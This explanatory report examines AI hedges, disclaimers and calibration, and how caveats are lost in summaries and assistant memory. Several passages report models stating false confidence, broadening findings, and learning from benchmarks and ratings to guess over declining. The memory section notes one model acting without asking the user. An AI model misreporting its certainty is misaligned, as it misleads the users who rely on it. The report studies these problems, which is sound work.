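Highlighting words and leaving out the answer both made people reject more wrong advice. They also seem to have made people reject more right advice, though that effect was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer clearly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Bo and colleagues measure this ability by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. The ratio was 1.17 for unchanged advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer (0.71 ÷ 0.44).

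This counts against the view that general warnings are the weakest option, but it is a single result. None of the three changes improved discrimination on the jars. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons between this ratio and the control group's, because they scored the jar estimates in three ways. As with Graham's 20 spending categories, that many comparisons can easily produce one positive result by chance, so p = 0.04 for one of them is not strong evidence.

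Participants were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice. When the disclaimer group followed advice, though, their confidence rose less if the advice was wrong.

### Why rejecting more answers can leave people worse off

Suppose a model answers 100 of Graham's questions, 90 of them correctly, and he follows every answer. Then a warning makes him reject 20% of the answers, right and wrong alike, so he rejects 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones. He now follows 8 wrong answers instead of 10, and a researcher who measured only overreliance would report that the warning had cut it by a fifth.

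But Graham still needs answers to those 20 questions. If he guesses and gets half of them right, his total is

80 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.50 = 82

which is eight fewer than before the warning. In general,

change in accuracy = share rejected × (accuracy of what replaces the answers − model's accuracy on them)

so here it is 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.90), or −8 percentage points. The warning would help if Graham took the 20 questions to a source that is right 98% of the time. He would then be right about 92 times (72 + 19.6). The same amount of scepticism leaves him worse off if he guesses and better off if he checks, which is a good reason to measure checking separately.

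This sum leaves out how serious each mistake is. The warning makes Graham reject nine right answers for every wrong one. If he does nothing when he rejects an answer, the warning is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as following a right one does good. That could easily be true of advice to stop taking a medicine, but hardly of advice on removing a stain. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the ratio rises to 99 to 1, so a warning that people apply to right and wrong answers alike becomes harder to justify as models improve.

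### How people respond to hedges

Readers are very sensitive to how a model words its confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
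| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. A sample that small could produce the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" by chance, but not the larger gap between the top and bottom of the table.

Confident wording also persuades people in other languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of a model's answer, then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They relied on confident openings 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese.

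To estimate how often this would mislead people, Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a separate set of exam questions and asked it to state its confidence in words. Between 11% and 16% of its confident answers in those four languages were wrong. Multiplying this error rate by the rate at which participants relied on confident answers gives a 7.5% chance in English, and 11.7% in Japanese, that a reader relies on a confident answer that is wrong. These figures combine results from two different tasks and don't count people who were actually misled, since the participants never saw the rest of the answer. Rathi and colleagues also point out that people rely even more on plain answers, which express no level of confidence, than on confident ones.

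*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on a harder decision than whether to look up a capital city, where looking it up is clearly the safer option. The study's 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The fourth group saw no AI answers.

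People who saw unhedged answers got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, which was not significantly better than with unhedged answers. The group without AI did best, at 74.2%.

Hedges changed all three outcomes to some extent. In the first-person group, confidence in the AI's answer averaged 3.44 out of 5 when it carried a hedge and 3.88 when it didn't. Participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, although they didn't click the links in hedged answers any more often. They agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% in the group without hedges.

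Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges still helped, because the AI was wrong half the time and participants had a better source, the internet. Nearly everyone in the group without AI searched it, and that group was right far more often than the AI.

With a better model, the same hedges could do harm. Kim and colleagues also compared accuracy on hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

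| Hedge | AI was right: accuracy without → with the hedge | AI was wrong: accuracy without → with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong, so it improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right less than 74% of the time (8.4 ÷ 11.4). For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is 57% (15.2 ÷ 26.9). These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but many current models would exceed them on questions like these. A developer who added hedges to such a model's answers at random, as the experiment did, would make users less accurate.

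The obvious improvement is to hedge the answers most likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how much this would help. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these partly indicate whether its answer is right. The researchers took these probabilities from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, and asked people to read the models' explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

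When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. Chance would be 50%. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

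Steyvers and colleagues then showed other participants explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases from existing responses, so nobody used a system that hedged this way throughout.

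Matching the hedges to the model's confidence gave participants a better idea of which answers to doubt, but in the multiple-choice experiments, where they also gave their own answer after reading the model's, it did not make their answers more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time, so they had nothing better to replace the answers they doubted. Kim's participants, by contrast, had uninformative hedges but a good search engine.

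Marking uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying it. Participants who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens (words or parts of words) agreed with the AI more and were more confident in their own answers than those who saw it marked on larger units. This may be because marking a few words as doubtful makes the others look as though someone has checked them, but that explanation would need its own test.

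Outside the laboratory, the effect of hedges looks small. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations, using a language model to label whether the user's next message accepted the answer, checked it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenged it. When the chatbot had expressed uncertainty, checking was slightly more common relative to challenging. The data can't show whether the hedge caused this, since chatbots may hedge more on questions that people would check anyway. The data also don't capture searches people made outside the chat, and most of the recorded checks were requests to the same chatbot that gave the answer.

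### If every answer carries a hedge

A common objection to hedging is that models will hedge so often that people learn to ignore it. Bo and colleagues raise this problem for disclaimers, comparing it to alarm fatigue from too many false alarms. Their participants saw only four pieces of advice and Kim's saw at most eight answers, which is too few to test whether people start ignoring warnings over time.

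Comparing Japanese with English provides some indirect evidence. Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers, and models do too when they answer in Japanese. When Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to express its confidence, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, compared with about 4% in English. Yet the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. They seem to have treated the hedge partly as good manners. But they also relied more on confident answers in Japanese, so frequent hedging may not fully explain the difference. They had also learned these habits over years of talking to other people, not from a chatbot.

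The best reply to the objection is that people will indeed ignore constant hedges, and they would be right to. A hedge is useful if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The table shows three ways of hedging for a model that gets 90 of 100 answers right.

| How the model hedges | Hedged answers | Share of hedged answers that are wrong | Share of other answers that are wrong |
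|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 100 | 10% | None left unhedged |
| 15 answers at random | 15 | 10% | 10% |
| 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 15 | 40% | 4.7% |

In the first two rows, a hedged answer is as likely to be wrong as the average answer, so the hedge gives Graham no reason to treat it differently. In the third row, a hedged answer is more than eight times as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one. If he has time to check 15 answers and chooses hedged ones, he will find on average 1.5 of the 10 mistakes when the hedges are random and 6 when they vary with accuracy. These figures don't show how closely real models' hedges track their accuracy.

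People did better with Kim's random hedges, but they couldn't know that the hedges were random, and most assumed they meant something. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected that the hedge was there to avoid liability or because the developer had restricted medical advice. With longer use, more people would presumably notice that hedged answers were right as often as the others and stop paying attention to the hedges.

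A disclaimer is the same on every output, so it doesn't help people pick out the inaccurate answers. It can correct someone who thinks that chatbots don't make mistakes, but it does little for the 73% of young investors in the FCA's research who already knew that AI can be inaccurate.

A warning can describe where an AI system tends to fail without commenting on each answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which reading short descriptions of this kind helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues consider such warnings promising, but the evidence is limited. None of the studies they reviewed tested whether people check more carefully on high-risk subjects than on low-risk ones.

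For brainstorms, a targeted warning could also alert people to missing items, which hedges on the listed items can't do. Kim, Steyvers, Rathi and their colleagues all used questions with one right answer, where the only thing to doubt is the answer on the screen. Graham's list was a problem because of what it left out, so even perfectly accurate hedges on its items wouldn't have helped him. A line such as "this list may leave out side effects of medicines you haven't mentioned" would have pointed him to his blood pressure tablets.

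## Can language models say accurately how sure they are?

A model can hedge its wrong answers more often than its right ones only if it can tell, at least roughly, which are which. Models can partly do this. When they state how sure they are as a percentage, the answers they give higher percentages are usually more likely to be right. But the percentages are often too high, by about 50 points in one recent test. Most models also express little doubt in words unless asked, probably in part because of how developers train and test them.

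### Measuring calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Researchers test a model in the same way. They ask it many questions with known answers, sort its answers into bands by stated confidence, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

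ECE = sum over all bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap in that band is 20 points. If it gives another 50 answers at 60% confidence and 30 are right, the second band has no gap, and the ECE is

(100 ÷ 150) × 20 + (50 ÷ 150) × 0 ≈ 13.3 points

which papers usually write as 0.133. The vertical bars mean that the sign of each gap doesn't count, so overconfidence in one band can't cancel out underconfidence in another.

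A low ECE doesn't make a model's confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help Graham decide which answers to check. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a model that is perfectly calibrated because it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

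Researchers, including Steyvers and colleagues, therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random scores 50%, and always giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones scores 100%.

### Four sources of a confidence figure

A language model's confidence can be read from its token probabilities. The model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, so if it gives "Yes" 90% and "No" 10%, its confidence in "Yes" is 90%. Reading these numbers takes almost no extra computation, but commercial developers often hide them. Longer answers are also harder to score, because the same claim can be worded in many ways.

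A model's confidence can be estimated without access to its internals by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agree. If it names the same year in nine out of ten attempts, its estimated confidence in that year is 90%. But ten attempts take about ten times as much computation as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage, which works with any chatbot, though few users would think to do it. Or they can convert the model's own words, such as "likely" or "I'm not sure", into numbers. Words fit most naturally into an answer, but they are the hardest of the four to make accurate. Readers attach different probabilities to the same phrase, and a model may not use a phrase consistently.

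### What "I believe" means to different readers

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 ratings, from 0 to 100, of how confident hedged sentences sounded. They consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". To get usable averages, they kept only the 12,762 ratings that were close enough to those of their most careful raters.

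This disagreement limits how accurately a model can convey its confidence in words. Suppose a model writes "I believe" with answers that are right half the time. It is perfectly calibrated for readers who take the phrase to mean 50%, but readers who take it to mean 30% will reject too many of those answers, and readers who take it to mean 70% will accept too many.

Tao and colleagues used their ratings to train a small program that converts hedged sentences into percentages, then tested chatbots on short factual questions. The table gives the ECE of four models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a difficult set of questions.

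| Model | Ordinary wording | Wording when the prompt asked for hedges | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

The errors are large partly because the questions are hard. GPT-5 mini got only about 20% of them right, so confident wording was usually a mistake.

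A simple instruction to hedge when uncertain cut Claude Sonnet 4's error by almost two thirds and raised its discrimination from 62% to 82%. Tao and colleagues conclude that models have information about their own uncertainty but need a prompt to express it in words. GPT-5 was an exception, as its error hardly changed and its discrimination rose only from 50% to 53%. Its discrimination was 72% when it gave percentages instead, so it had some information about which answers were wrong that it did not express in words.

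Training can partly replace the prompt. Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to match its hedges to how often its answers agreed when it was asked the same question repeatedly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.44 to 0.28 on one set of questions, but only from 0.78 to 0.76 on SimpleQA.

### Whether models use hedges consistently

A model could say "perhaps" where most people would say "almost certainly" and still be informative if it always used the word for the same level of confidence, because regular users could learn what it meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

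Researchers picked out the hedge in each sentence of a model's answer. To estimate the model's confidence in that sentence, they generated more answers to the same question and counted how many did not contradict it. They then averaged the estimates for all sentences containing "perhaps" and took the result as the level of confidence the word expressed for that model on that set of questions.

On new questions from the same set, these meanings predicted the model's confidence with an average error of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. On questions from other sets, the error was 12 to 29 points. So a user who learned what a model meant by "perhaps" in answers to history questions could be misled by the same word in answers to medical ones.

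The hedges also differed little in meaning. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the confidence levels they conveyed was only 8% of the average. If the average was 80% confidence, a typical hedge would be within about six points of that, so "probably" and "possibly" would mean nearly the same thing.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across sets of questions, but much of that consistency came from plain statements, which Liu and Cohan had counted as a type of hedge. When they removed plain statements, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With many models, a reader can therefore learn more from whether a sentence contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains.

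These results depend on measuring a model's confidence by how often its answers agree with each other, so a model that repeats the same false claim counts as confident. They show whether how sure a model sounds matches how consistent its answers are, but not whether what it says is true.

### Why training discourages hedging

Models are often better calibrated after the first stage of training than when they are released. In that stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and it does best when its probabilities match how often each possible next word occurs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper. The charts show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after the first stage and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward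 a model for answers that score well.

Kalai and colleagues compare a model to a student taking an exam. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A student who is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, and nothing by writing "I don't know". Guessing never lowers the student's score, however unsure the student is.

Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave none. The tenth gave some, but under its marking guide, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer containing factual errors.

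Two OpenAI models show the effect. The first three columns come from Kalai and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, and the last column gives a score after deducting a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Score per 100 questions with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

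o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5 mini on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The higher score didn't reflect greater knowledge, because when the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Someone who is right with probability p then expects to score

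p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

by answering, and 0 by saying "I don't know". The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. Someone who is 80% sure should answer, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Someone who is 70% sure should decline, because 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.)

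In February 2026, researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and described the scoring in each question. The models declined more questions as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. When the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

A simple remedy was to have the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. With ordinary questions, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. But when each wrong answer lost a point, it raised GPT-5's score on the same questions from 5 to 28 per 100.

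It is harder to show that these tests are the main cause of overconfidence. Developers choose data and methods partly by looking at public test scores, but those scores are not training rewards. GPT-5 mini declined to answer most questions in a test that gave no credit for declining, so developers can evidently resist the incentive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that training several models with a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

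### Ratings that favour confident wording

Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, often through a reward model, a program that learns to predict those ratings. If raters prefer confident answers to hedged ones, the chatbot will learn to sound confident. *Relying on the Unreliable*, which measured reliance on openings such as "I am certain it's", also examined human ratings used in training and found a bias against text that expressed uncertainty.

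*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward model that scores confidence and detail above accuracy will push a chatbot towards making up details. The argument is theoretical and does not measure how strongly real reward models have this effect. Language models that grade other models' answers have a related weakness. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

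Raters may have good reasons to dislike hedges. A hedge on an obviously right answer wastes the reader's time, and a rater who can't tell which answers are wrong has no way to reward hedges in the right places. Training a model on raters' preference for confident wording can therefore make it sound more confident than it should, even when the raters don't prefer false confidence.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

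Disclaimers have become rarer in models' medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 models three times each between February and April 2025. It counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice.

| Year of the models' release | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
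|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline is real but less regular than it looks in the table. The figure for 2022 comes entirely from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the figure for 2024 comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. Comparing only OpenAI's models is fairer, and their disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and then to zero for GPT-4.5. For medical images, the average rate fell from 19.6% for models from 2023 to 1.05% for those from 2025.

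Sharma and colleagues did not count "I suggest you consult your physician" as a disclaimer, because it doesn't mention the model's own limits. That advice may be more useful to a patient than a disclaimer, so we can't conclude from their count that newer models give less cautious advice. The researchers also used the models through a programming interface (API) rather than chatbot apps, which may display their own warnings. Results may also differ in other subjects, since nearly all the investment answers that Winder and colleagues collected included a disclaimer.

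The more accurate image models tended to include fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues see this as a danger, because even an accurate model can't replace a doctor. They recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Disclaimers were never common in answers about the safety of medicines, where Graham most needed one. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in only 0.3% of those answers, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

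### How recent models perform

The best models from early 2026 can state how sure they are about as accurately as a careful person on a short quiz. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

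Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, so a recent release doesn't guarantee good calibration. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

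Calibration also varies by task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, on a test of filling gaps in proofs. The other models did worse. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating, the error was under one percentage point.

GPT-5.6 Sol's highest confidence ratings were much less reliable in a September test in which models had to find evidence and answer questions. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the model gave nearly all its answers a confidence rating between 90% and 100%. In one condition, the 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

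An error of that size can reverse a decision about whether to check. Suppose a mistake would cost Graham $1,000 and a reliable check costs $20. If he trusts the stated confidence, he would expect to lose $15 by not checking, so he would skip the check, but his expected loss at the actual error rate is $171, which makes the check worth $20.

The largest gap comes from a much harder task, predicting success on unsolved math problems. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They then removed problems that were unclear or already solved, leaving 87.

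| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 |

Weighting each gap by the number of problems gives an ECE of 51.3 points. If the model's stated percentages had been accurate, it would have solved about 54 problems, but it solved nine. Solving nine open problems is impressive, and the Lean proof checker accepted all nine solutions, but anyone who had planned around those percentages would have been badly misled.

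The test was also likely to make the model look overconfident, because it included only problems where the model had put its chances at 50% or more. Selecting problems with high estimates tends to pick out overestimates. The model may have judged its chances more accurately on the problems the test left out.

Its ranking of the problems was still useful. When a problem it solved was compared with one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only a few problems would do well to start with the highest-rated ones. Graham can likewise use a model's percentages to decide which answers to check first, but he shouldn't use them to decide whether to check an answer at all.

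### What perfect calibration would leave out

Suppose a future model were perfectly calibrated and gave Graham his ten causes of dizziness with percentages, from dehydration at 46% to internal bleeding at 1%. Internal bleeding might matter most, because missing it could kill him, while treating dehydration he doesn't have would only mean drinking a few extra glasses of water. The percentages measure confidence, but they don't measure how harmful each mistake would be, and they don't measure coverage or fit.

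The percentages also wouldn't show what the list was for. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain hasn't advised anyone to cancel a picnic. Similarly, "dehydration, 46%" would be equally accurate as a question to raise with a doctor or as a reason to drink more water and stay at home.

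## What happens to a caveat when AI output is summarised or passed on?

A lot of AI output reaches people second-hand, and even a well-calibrated caveat doesn't help someone who never sees it. Someone might paste a chatbot's answer into an email, ask for a summary of the thread, put one line on a slide, or let an AI assistant save it for later. The caveat can be lost whenever one of these steps shortens or rewords the text.

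Suppose the manager of Graham's bus depot asks a chatbot whether a delivery of brake parts will arrive on time. The answer includes "early figures suggest the supplier may be late, unconfirmed". "Early" means more data will follow, "figures" gives the source, "suggest" means the evidence is weak, "may" means the delay might not happen, and "unconfirmed" means nobody has checked. The table is an invented example of how these qualifiers could disappear.

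| Where the claim appears | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | Early figures suggest the supplier may be late, unconfirmed | Nothing |
| Summary of the chat | Figures suggest the supplier will be late | "Early", "may" and "unconfirmed" |
| Slide | Supplier late | The source, and the fact that this was a forecast |
| Assistant's memory | The supplier delivers late | The fact that it concerned one delivery |

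The chat answer described a possible delay to one order, but the note in memory describes delays as a habit, even though each version looks like a reasonable shortening of the one before.

### Summaries that are broader than their source

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They tested the older models from January 2024 and the newer ones in March 2025. They looked for three kinds of broadening: a finding about a study's participants becomes a claim about a whole category of people, the past tense becomes the present, or a description becomes a recommendation.

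Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained one of these kinds of broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of the models' summaries contained one, with ranges covering different prompts.

| Model | Extra summaries with a broad conclusion, per 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 to 19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 to 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 to 36 |
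| Llama 2 70B | 31 |
| DeepSeek | 26 to 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 to 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 to 73 |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies mostly backfired. DeepSeek's figure rose from 26 with a simple request to 67 with the added instruction, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. In a separate comparison using full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts wrote for other doctors. Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than those experts.

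Under Peters and Chin-Yee's strict definition, a summary draws a broad conclusion if it reports that coffee "does not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat when the abstract reported that it "did not". Many readers would accept that change. The study measured whether summaries matched their sources, not whether the broader claims were false. The four older models turned descriptions into recommendations in only 0.5% to 5% of summaries, and made the opposite change about as often. When a summary dropped a caveat, it was usually the limit on whom a finding applied to and when.

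In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may learn to overgeneralise from their training texts, since human experts overgeneralise too. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions, including unqualified ones, more highly than laypeople or experts did, which may partly explain why models overgeneralise.

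### Newer models and repeated rewriting

Nobody seems to have repeated that study exactly on newer models. The closest study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured changes in how certain a text sounds. Models rewrote 397 scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and GPT-5.4-mini judged which version of each sounded more certain. The table gives the results for the largest model tested from each of three developers.

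| Model | Rewrites that sounded more certain | Rewrites that sounded less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Newer models evidently still change how certain a claim sounds, but they don't always make it sound more certain. GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, which is also a distortion if the original finding was solid. Human journalists changed the certainty of 23.9% of the same findings, fewer than any of the models, though they were not working to the same instructions. These percentages are approximate because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, though the model judge matched the average human view better than a typical individual did.

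One might expect the damage to build up with every rewrite. If each had an independent 20% chance of making a claim sound more certain, the chance that at least one of five would do so is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

In practice, the added certainty built up more slowly. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite, so the first summary may matter more than how many people forward it.

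In medicine, dropping the word "possible" can change a patient's treatment. For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b turn 1,200 clinical documents into handover summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. When the models kept a medical item, such as a suspected pneumonia, they kept its original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They turned 38% to 45% of the items into definite statements. These figures cover more than hedged statements, because over a third of the items in the source documents were plain negatives, such as "no evidence of pneumonia".

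The models could often recognise the uncertainty they removed. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level from five options 78% of the time. Explicitly telling models to keep hedges raised the best result to 63%, and in Belem's study, similar instructions still left about 40% of rewrites altered. The patient versions lost more than the clinicians' summaries, and patients are less able to check what a doctor originally wrote.

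Informal hedges may be especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos mainly lost conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. If a colleague says "I think they might be late, but don't quote me", a summary will probably drop "don't quote me" first.

### What an assistant remembers

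Many AI assistants save short notes about a conversation, which a model reads in later conversations without seeing the original exchange. These notes can lose a caveat that was expressed only by the form of a verb. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave three models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The first suggests that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, the models stored the first kind of statement as "works" and left its partner unchanged, and they never made only the reverse error. In the same way, "the supplier is running late" could become "the supplier runs late".

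The memory product mem0 also removed "for now" from 91 of 128 notes and "at the moment" from 104 of 128, usually leaving a date. Such changes in wording affected what some models did next. GLM-5.2 acted without asking the user on 64% of notes with "works" and 40% of those with "is working". Kimi K2.6 acted without asking more often when the note said "is working", and the difference did not affect some other models, so no single wording is safe for every model.

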